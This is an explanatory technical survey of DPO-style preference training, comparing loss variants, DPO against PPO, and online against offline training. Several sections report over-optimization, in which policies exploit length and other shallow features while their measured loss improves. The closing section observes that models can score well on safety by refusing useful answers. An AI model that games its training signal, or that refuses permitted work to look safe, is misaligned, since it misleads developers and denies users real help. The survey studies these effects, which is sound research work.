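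To see how this can favor "Yes", suppose each vector is a single number for how negative the token's meaning is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". The number for "No" minus the number for "Never" is −1, so training lowers the hidden state. If it falls by 1, the score of "Yes" rises by 1, while the scores of "No" and "Never" fall by 1 and 2. Starting from probabilities of 0.10 for "Yes", 0.60 for "No" and 0.30 for "Never", the model ends at 0.51, 0.41 and 0.08. The probability of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

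For longer answers, the hidden states along the way matter too. Write H(y) for the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of answer y. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − H(chosen) · H(chosen)

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset, with no training. A test of this prediction used sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at five levels of the score, with a separate DPO run on each set. Training on higher-scoring sets lowered the probability of the chosen answers further, while training on low-scoring pairs raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure proposed in earlier work, did not predict displacement. Pairs with high CHES scores often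 had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points to an imbalance in the loss. Cutting the rejected answer's probability to a tenth adds as much to the margin as multiplying the chosen answer's probability by ten. The same absolute change in probability therefore affects the loss more when it is applied to the less likely answer, which is increasingly the rejected one as training succeeds. The rejected answer's log-probability also has no lower limit, so the loss can approach zero even if the chosen answer becomes less likely.

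### Training for refusals that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried ordinary DPO on a safety task. They had two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two answers to every unsafe prompt they took from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a general reward model chose between the answers when both or neither refused. The researchers then trained each model on its own pairs, solely to make it refuse unsafe prompts.

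After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out test prompts. The models had already refused most of the time, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. These pairs resemble "No" against "Never" because the models were learning to prefer one refusal over another. Both refusals lost probability, and some of it went to answers that complied with the request.

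Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores (here adjusted for length) than pairs with one of each. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates dropped again beyond that, so a developer who follows this recipe discards at least 85% of the data. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled answers from many different models also avoided displacement, so collecting clearly different answers is an alternative to filtering.

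### Does displacement matter in ordinary training?

Displacement, in which training makes the chosen responses less likely, is well established. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that after Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) on 92,900 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, many chosen summaries had become far less likely. A modified loss called SquaredPO reduced these drops but did not eliminate them.

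There is less agreement about where the lost probability goes. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that it can move to answers outside the pair, especially ones that were already likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a toy problem with a single preference pair. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, both sequences in the pair lost probability, and sequences the network had never trained on gained it. For real answers of several hundred tokens, nobody can list all the alternatives, and Razin and colleagues leave the general question open. They chose refusals partly because a judge can easily sort the results into good and bad.

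Rafailov and colleagues argue in the same 2024 paper that some fall in the chosen answers' probability is unavoidable. Developers often run SFT on the chosen answers first, so those answers look roughly like samples from the reference model. Over such samples, the average of log(π/πref) equals −KL(πref, π), a KL divergence with its usual order reversed, so the average turns negative once the policy changes. If the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and training raises the better one to 0.73 and lowers the other to 0.27, this average is −0.12 even though the policy has improved. In their experiments, summaries got better at first as the chosen answers became less likely, and got worse only after a certain point.

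This argument applies to the average, and it depends on the chosen answers resembling the reference model's own. Some falls are still harmful, as the refusal experiment shows. A chosen answer's probability can also fall for a good reason. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step raises an answer's probability when its true rate of winning comparisons exceeds the rate implied by the current policy, so an answer whose implied rate is already too high should lose probability.

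DPO can plausibly harm performance on mathematics, because few answers are correct and displaced probability will mostly land on wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning. But Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found improvements using preference pairs built from models' own attempts at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DPO raised accuracy on new problems from 31% to 49% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 76% to 84% for one with 7 billion.

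### Over-optimization

A policy can also get worse while its loss is still improving, for reasons unrelated to any particular pair. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in RLHF before DPO existed. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimized against the second while tracking the gold score. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was reasonable to hope that it would avoid the problem.

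Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO and similar methods can over-optimize. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries from the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. At low values of β, most runs of the largest model did best after only a quarter of an epoch. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO kept the policy closer to the reference model and over-optimized less.

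A formula from the RLHF work fitted the results well:

win rate ≈ d × (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. When both are positive, the curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1, and moving further from the reference model makes the answers worse.

For DPO, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate, so they gave little warning when it fell. These experiments used small models, one main task and a model as judge, but Barla and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in 2026 with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their DPO models improved for a few epochs on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model judges answers to general instructions, and then dropped off sharply. The version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was not the best one.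 To stop in time, a developer therefore has to generate answers and judge them.

PEPO, which Barla and colleagues propose to counter over-optimization, trains several policies, each on a separate part of the data. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights while the original ones stay frozen. To combine the policies, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any of them gives each answer, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. An answer that only one policy favors is therefore unlikely to appear. For example, suppose one policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. Leaving aside a correction factor, the lowest values are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.10, which rescale to 0.77, 0.08 and 0.15.

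Summing these minimum values over all possible texts is infeasible, so PEPO draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the others agree. A faster version applies a similar rule at each token. With enough policies (three for Llama, two for the 7-billion-parameter models), the faster version's win rate rose and then stayed level instead of dropping. At its best epoch, PEPO beat the initial Llama model in 76.1% of comparisons, against 69.7% for DPO with an added likelihood term. For Mistral-7B the figures were 87.2% and 72.4%.

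PEPO takes more compute to run because several policies have to score every answer, and generation slows down most when they disagree. Adding policies also leaves fewer preference pairs to train each one, and the 7-billion-parameter models got worse with too many policies. PEPO does not produce a single set of weights, so it suits only the last stage of training.

### Longer answers

Models trained with DPO tend to write longer answers as training goes on, even after the extra length stops improving them. This is partly because judges often prefer longer answers, so length predicts which answer was chosen in the training data. The loss then makes length easy to exploit, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens.

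Suppose the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02. The log-ratios are 8 and 2, so at β = 0.1 the margin is 0.6, the same as in the worked pair. This margin comes from a small general shift towards the style of both answers, which adds up over more tokens in the longer one. The policy has learnt nothing about what makes the chosen answer better. If the rejected answer were longer, the same shift would make the margin negative, so the bias towards length depends on chosen answers being longer on average.

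Rafailov and colleagues used linear regression to test how much of the variation in the log-ratio of newly generated summaries their length explained. Length explained more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more for policies held close to the reference model. They suggest that models with little capacity, or little freedom to depart from the reference, rely on the simplest features in the data. Adding a length penalty improved length-corrected win rates, but the policies still over-optimized, so length is only one of the features that DPO can exploit.

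### Length-normalized DPO

A direct remedy is to divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, written |y|:

loss = −log σ( (β/|chosen|) × log [π(chosen | x) / πref(chosen | x)] − (β/|rejected|) × log [π(rejected | x) / πref(rejected | x)] )

In the example with 400 and 100 tokens, both averages are 0.02, so the margin is zero and the policy gains nothing from the difference in length. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) used this loss for that reason. In most of its pairs, the chosen answer was about 200 words long and the rejected one about 90, so a policy could have distinguished them by length alone.

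Averages per token are much smaller than sums, so β has to be larger. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) tried values from 2 to 15 in *GroupDPO*, whereas 0.1 is common for ordinary DPO. Averaging also breaks the derivation of DPO, which needs the log-probability of the whole answer, so minimizing the normalized loss no longer gives the policy that solves the RLHF objective. A token in a 100-token answer now counts four times as much as one in a 400-token answer, so training pushes harder against a flaw in a short answer than against the same flaw in a long one.

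Length normalization does nothing about displacement, because the loss still depends only on a difference.

### An added likelihood term

To stop chosen answers from becoming less likely, a developer can add the SFT loss on those answers to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss − (α/|chosen|) × log π(chosen | x)

The setting α controls the strength of the extra term. Researchers have published this combination under several names, including Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), and some versions don't divide by length. With α = 1 and a chosen answer of 100 tokens, the policy at −38 and −42 has a loss of 0.44 + 0.38 = 0.82, and the one at −45 and −49 has 0.44 + 0.45 = 0.89, so the two policies no longer have the same loss.

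Leng and colleagues report that the term was critical for both stability and performance when they trained on groups of good and bad answers to each prompt instead of single pairs. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that the term prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering the data raised refusals more. But the term also trains the policy to imitate the chosen answers, so if those are mediocre, or merely the less bad of two, it pulls the policy towards mediocre text. The developer has to tune α along with β.

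DPO can make a model worse at some tasks even when the chosen answers stay about as likely as before. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings, using length-normalized DPO with a likelihood term of weight 0.5 and eight random seeds. The chosen answers stayed about as likely, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely. Accuracy barely changed at extracting details from filings (−0.55 points), but it fell by 3.5 points at writing structured search commands and by 30 points on a task that required a bare category label. Most of the training pairs favored long analytical prose, which may explain the 30-point drop, but three tasks are too few to establish the cause. The study also had no comparison run without the likelihood term.

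Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, offer an explanation that would apply here. A rejected answer is rarely wrong throughout. It may contain correct arithmetic followed by one bad step, yet DPO pushes down the probability of every token. GAW-PO estimates for each rejected token whether pushing it down would work against the chosen answers, and reduces the penalty if so. It makes these estimates by comparing gradients before training starts, which took about 63 GPU-hours for 209,000 pairs (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), compared with 40 for the training run itself.

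### SimPO

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, removes the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the score:

loss = −log σ( (β/|chosen|) × log π(chosen | x) − (β/|rejected|) × log π(rejected | x) − γ )

The setting γ is the minimum amount by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. Widening the gap beyond this target still lowers the loss, but by less and less.

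*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes SimPO as DPO with a constant in place of the reference model, plus length normalization and the offset γ. The constant acts like a reference model that gives every token the same probability. That model's average log-probability per token is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the loss subtracts one answer's score from the other's.

SimPO addresses length bias. It also compares the probabilities the policy uses to generate text, averaged per token, whereas DPO compares only how far those probabilities have changed from the reference model's. SimPO saves memory by dropping the reference model, but nothing in its loss keeps the policy near its starting point, so only a low learning rate and early stopping limit the drift. The developer has two settings to tune, and chosen answers can still lose probability.

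### ORPO

ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), also from 2024, removes the separate SFT stage as well as the reference model. It starts from a pretrained model and trains on a sum of the SFT loss and a preference term:

loss = −log p(chosen) − λ log σ( log [p(chosen) / (1 − p(chosen))] − log [p(rejected) / (1 − p(rejected))] )

Here p is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which adjusts for length, and λ is the weight of the preference term. The odds are p/(1 − p). If the average log-probabilities per token are −0.38 and −0.42, p is 0.68 for the chosen answer and 0.66 for the rejected one, and the log-odds differ by 0.12.

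The SFT part of the loss works against displacement. But Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) report in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that combining the stages lowers quality. They split ORPO into an SFT stage followed by preference training, and multiplied the log-odds by a parameter that serves the same purpose as β. Both changes improved the results, but the first gives up single-stage training, ORPO's main attraction.

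The two policies from the start of this section show which of these losses react to displacement. In this example, both answers have 100 tokens, α and λ are 1, and γ is 0.5. β is 0.1 for ordinary DPO and 10 for the losses that average over tokens.

| Loss | Policy at −38 and −42 | Policy at −45 and −49 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 0.82 | 0.89 |
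| SimPO | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| ORPO | 1.01 | 1.09 |

Only the losses that include the likelihood of the chosen answer on its own favor the policy that made it more likely.

### Does any variant win consistently?

Papers that propose a new loss usually report that it beats DPO, but they use different models, data and amounts of tuning. Comparisons that hold these fixed have found much smaller differences.

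Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method separately, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates, mainly with Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. Results depended most on whether a loss compares the two answers with each other, as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO do, or scores each on its own. Cal-DPO, which scores them separately, is meant to stop chosen answers from losing probability. It brought no advantage in following general instructions, which suggests that displacement in such training is often benign, as Razin and colleagues had suspected.

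Li compared DPO with 19 other losses on GSM8K, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and five runs per loss. DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9%, but its difference from DPO was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Five runs are too few to rule out a real gain of that size. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, with a lower average of 38.2%.

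The order changed at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO came first with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9%, IPO with 81.4% and KTO (a loss that learns from single answers marked good or bad) with 80.2%. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but the evidence is weak. A software bug made repeated runs identical, and the reruns after the fix covered only the smaller models, so SimPO's two-point lead may be chance. The settings may also have put SimPO at a disadvantage. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, the average log-probabilities per token would have to differ by 5 to reach the target, so tokens in the chosen answer would have to be, on average, about 148 times as likely as those in the rejected one.

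The choice of loss made almost no difference outside the kind of problem used in training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores of five methods, including SFT and one form of reinforcement learning, differed by 19 points on GSM8K but by about half a point on harder competition problems and on tests of general reasoning.

Dutulescu and colleagues used each method to train a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the same 209,000 preference pairs, then averaged each model's scores on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, programming and question answering.

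| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT model before preference training | 39.86 |
| KTO | 40.29 |
| SimPO | 40.63 |
| IPO | 40.66 |
| DPO | 41.02 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 |

None of the established losses beat DPO, and KTO, the lowest scorer among them, was less than a point behind. When β was varied, DPO did best at about 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at 0.002, while GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and reached 47.8 at 0.002, above DPO's best result at any setting. That gain is far larger than any from changing the loss at the usual β. However, the result comes from GAW-PO's own developers and a single base model, so it needs to be replicated by other groups and on other models.

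No variant has yet performed best across models, tasks and research groups. Ordinary DPO with a well-tuned β and learning rate is still hard to beat. Changing the loss makes the most sense when a developer has seen a specific fault that the change addresses, such as answers getting longer or refusal rates falling.

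## How well DPO works compared with reinforcement learning

Whether DPO matches reinforcement learning is a separate question from which loss to use, and the evidence on it has shifted since 2023.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews. The sentiment classifier that had labeled the preference pairs also supplied the true reward, so the researchers could measure how much reward each method earned for a given KL divergence from the reference model. They did 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler methods, and tested the policy after every 100 steps. DPO earned the most reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores directly instead of a reward model. DPO and PPO optimize the same objective, so PPO earned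 less here because it optimized that objective poorly.

The second task was summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries in about 61% of cases and PPO's in 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of token more random, DPO's win rate held up much better than PPO's, which could fall to that of the original GPT-J.

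Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's preference depended on its instructions. It chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when told to consider both conciseness and coverage of the important points, but 47% of the time when told to consider only coverage. Human judges agreed with one another on 65% of these comparisons, so the two methods were fairly close.

The researchers then had the DPO and PPO policies summarize news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time. This was early evidence that DPO generalizes to new kinds of text at least as well as PPO, even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts.

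The third task, answering single questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, had no strong PPO baseline. The researchers tried a PPO model that others had published, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B. They used best-of-N sampling as a stand-in for PPO, in which a model generates N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. DPO did about as well with one answer as best-of-N sampling did with 128.

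These experiments were good evidence that DPO could compete with the PPO implementations people were using in 2023, but they didn't show how it would compare with PPO at its best.

### Better-tuned PPO

PPO's results depend heavily on implementation details, as Xu, Fu and colleagues showed with programming problems in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They started with a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model that, after SFT, solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in the APPS benchmark within five attempts. Basic PPO with a batch size of 64 cut this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages to a standard range brought it back to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Letting the reference model slowly follow the policy, instead of keeping it frozen, raised it further to 44.4%.

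With these changes, PPO did a little better than DPO on dialogue. Xu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with each method on the Helpful and Harmless dataset and used GPT-4 to compare the answers. PPO's answer won 42% of the comparisons, DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties.

The differences were far larger on programming. The table gives the 34-billion-parameter model's success rates on APPS within five attempts and on the harder CodeContests benchmark. For each CodeContests problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs, and ten were chosen for submission using public tests.

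| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition level | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | not tested | not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

A score of zero means that DPO destroyed an ability the model already had. After one epoch, the model was writing meaningless fragments of code. The training pairs were correct and incorrect programs supplied with the benchmark, not written by the model. Likelihood displacement could easily do damage in this setting, so the result is weak evidence of how DPO would perform with more suitable pairs. In Li's experiments on school mathematics, where the pairs came from models' own attempts, DPO raised accuracy substantially.

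Iterative DPO's failure on APPS is harder to dismiss because the preference labels were almost perfect. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and the benchmark's tests determined which were correct. When all five failed, the researchers used a correct program from the dataset as the chosen answer. Iterative DPO still lowered the success rate at all three model sizes they tried. PPO did not always help either. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 30.0% of the introductory problems before PPO and 29.4% after it.

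### The same data for both methods

Programs are unusual in that tests can check them. For general assistants, the best-controlled comparison is *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The study trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2, with each method on each of five preference datasets. DPO trained on the pairs directly, while PPO used the same prompts and a reward model fitted to the same pairs. The scores are averages over six categories of ability, covering 11 benchmarks. Tülu 2 scored 56.8 before preference training.

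| Preference dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by a small but statistically significant average of 0.7 points. On average, it scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. It may have done better in reasoning because models trained with PPO were much more likely to write out their steps on a mathematics problem. PPO also scored an average of 2.3 points higher in safety, but almost all of that gain came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena. On the other four, the two methods' safety scores differed by less than a point.

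The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. If two methods are trained on different data, a difference in their scores could therefore easily come from the data rather than the algorithms.

Comparisons on equal data also leave out two things that PPO can use and ordinary DPO can't: a reward model larger than the policy, and prompts without labelled answers. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback from 62.2 to 62.8, mainly through better mathematics. With the larger reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, PPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62%.

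### Offline and online training

DPO in its original form is offline, meaning it trains on answers that are fixed before training starts. PPO is online, meaning the policy generates new answers during training and the reward model scores them.

Preference pairs are on-policy if their answers come from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from other models. A fixed dataset starts out on-policy if the SFT model generated its answers, but it becomes less so as training changes the model.

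The DPO and IPO losses also work online. At each step, the policy generates two answers to a prompt, a separate model trained on preference pairs picks the better one, and the policy trains on the new pair with the usual loss. Researchers can therefore compare offline and online training with the same loss, which separates the effect of training on newly generated answers from the other differences between DPO and PPO.

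In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared offline and online training with the IPO loss on four datasets. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled every pair in place of human judges. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly, while online training used a smaller preference model, fitted to the same pairs, to label new answers from the policy. The policies had 770 million parameters in most runs.

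Online and offline training both eventually over-optimized. Online training generally gave better answers at the same KL divergence, and its best results were better than offline training's on all four datasets. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so uneven tuning can't explain the gap.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found a similar gap using the DPO loss itself. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge the results. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries formed the new pair. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO's, with the same starting model, settings and number of training steps.

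### Competing explanations for the gap

Online training's advantage over DPO is puzzling because its labels come from a model that learned only from the original preference pairs, so sampling new answers adds no information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that online training and DPO lead to the same policy in an idealized case, where training is exact and the reward model can represent the same set of rewards as the policy's implicit reward. The gap must therefore come from something the idealized case leaves out.

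The two studies tested several candidates.

| Possible explanation | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Tang and colleagues saved all the answers from an online run, shuffled them, and trained offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The offline answers are too poor | Tang and colleagues had a strong online policy write both answers in every pair | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
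| The policy is too small | Tang and colleagues tried policies with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed, but slowly |
| Extra samples make the optimization easier | Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the data for online DPO by adding prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Swamy and colleagues used only pairs written by the SFT model | Online DPO still improved on offline DPO |
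| Judging is easier to learn than writing | Swamy and colleagues used two tasks where judging should be no easier | The advantage all but disappeared |

Tang and colleagues found that policies trained offline ranked preference pairs less accurately than a separate preference model. This doesn't seem to explain why offline training does worse, because a policy's ranking accuracy didn't predict the quality of its answers. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. Online policies ranked about half correctly, no better than chance, but still wrote better answers.

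They concluded that sampling from the current policy matters in itself. The shuffled dataset supports this, since it contained exactly the same answers and labels as the online run. Training on those pairs in their original order matched the online run, and light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling made the results much worse. The policy seems to learn best from a pair when it might plausibly write such answers itself. In another test, having the SFT model write at least one answer in each pair helped more than making the two answers very different in quality.

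Swamy and colleagues favor the last explanation in the table. A reward model only has to recognize a good summary, which may take a fairly simple rule. DPO has no separate reward model, and its implicit reward is a sum over the probabilities of individual tokens. To learn what makes a summary good, it must therefore also learn to write one token by token, which is harder with limited data. Online training first learns the simple rule, then searches only for policies that score well under it.

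Several of their results fit this account. Separate reward models ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, even when both started from the same model and used the same data. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

They then tested two tasks where the account predicts no advantage. The first was writing two-word summaries, which leaves little difference in difficulty between judging a summary and writing one. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most. The second task rewarded summaries for sharing words, in order, with a particular human-written summary. A judge has to know that summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online DPO did not improve on offline DPO in this task.

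These tests don't rule out the alternatives. A fixed dataset covers two-word summaries better than long ones because there are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so an explanation based on coverage would also predict a smaller gap. The gap also stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the size of the dataset, whereas the account implies that it should vanish with enough preference data.

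It also can't easily explain why offline training did poorly on the shuffled dataset, where a separate preference model had labelled every pair. But the two accounts are compatible. In the successful online runs of both studies, a separate model judged answers close to what the policy was currently writing. A separate model also judged the answers in the shuffled dataset, but those came from many stages of training.

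### Iterative DPO

A developer can get much of this benefit without sampling at every step. In iterative DPO, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, a judge labels them, and ordinary DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The updated policy then becomes the reference model for the next round. Working in rounds is reasonable because the finding that light shuffling does no harm suggests that the answers can be slightly out of date.

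In summarization experiments by Swamy and colleagues, one round of online DPO further improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels. A second pass through the original pairs didn't produce the same improvement.

On the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, iterative DPO closed part of the gap between DPO and PPO. Xu and colleagues scored the answers with a reward model not used in training, and the average scores were 0.53 for SFT, 0.61 for DPO, 0.68 for iterative DPO and 0.72 for PPO. When GPT-4 compared answers from PPO and iterative DPO directly, it preferred PPO's in 36% of cases and iterative DPO's in 28%, and the rest were ties.

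Iterative DPO is a compromise between DPO's simplicity and PPO's results. It avoids PPO's value model but, unlike standard DPO, it requires generating answers during training and usually a reward model too.

### DPO as one stage among several

Recent open models combine DPO with reinforcement learning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo 2 models with SFT, then DPO with some on-policy pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

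Its successor, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), uses the same three stages. The Think version writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the developers published scores after every stage, including a longer reinforcement learning run released as Olmo 3.1. The last row is the plain average of all 17 published scores.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning (3.1) |
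|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (harder precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
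| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| Average of all 17 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 |

DPO raised 14 of the 17 scores and added 2.0 points to the average, slightly more than the first run of reinforcement learning added afterwards. Its gains in mathematics and programming, in contrast to the collapse on CodeContests, show that DPO can improve reasoning when the preference pairs suit the task. Its largest gain was in general chat, where no program can check the answer.

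Reinforcement learning did much better than DPO at following precise instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. DPO had made the model worse at these. Extending reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps brought the largest improvement of all, but by then the model had lost everything it had gained from DPO in general chat. The 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, with average scores of 62.2 after SFT, 64.3 after DPO and 67.1 after reinforcement learning.

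DPO also seems to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved models more after DPO than directly after SFT. They point out that most other open reasoning models use only some of these three stages. For example, OpenThoughts3 used only SFT, and SmolLM used SFT and DPO.

Scores from a single sequence of training stages can't fully separate the stages' contributions, because each stage builds on the last. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore compares five sequences: SFT alone, and SFT followed by DPO, by reinforcement learning, or by both in either order.

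Researchers continued to use DPO in 2026, but not always together with reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 recipe, with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs, but leaves out reinforcement learning. Of the 13 Olmo 3 models examined in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), six went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

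### DPO as a safety method

Developers also use preference training to stop models from giving harmful answers. Xu and colleagues tested DPO for this on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with each answer labeled safe or unsafe. They marked the more helpful answer as chosen if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had been through SFT on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, and scored the results with SafeRLHF's own evaluation models. Helpfulness is measured relative to the model released with SafeRLHF, so a negative score means less helpful than that model.

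| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, after four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Plain DPO did poorly, partly because the starting model wrote quite differently from the answers in the dataset. Further SFT on the dataset's safe answers reduced this mismatch. Dropping pairs with two unsafe answers also helped, since such pairs train the policy to prefer one harmful answer over another. Similarly, in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, pairs of similar answers caused most of the problems.

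Dropping the pairs with two safe answers made the model even safer, but much less helpful. Under the labelling rule, only those pairs recorded which answer was more helpful, so the model could no longer learn that from the data. Iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but also less helpful. A model can score well on safety by avoiding any useful answer, so safety rates mean little unless helpfulness is also measured.

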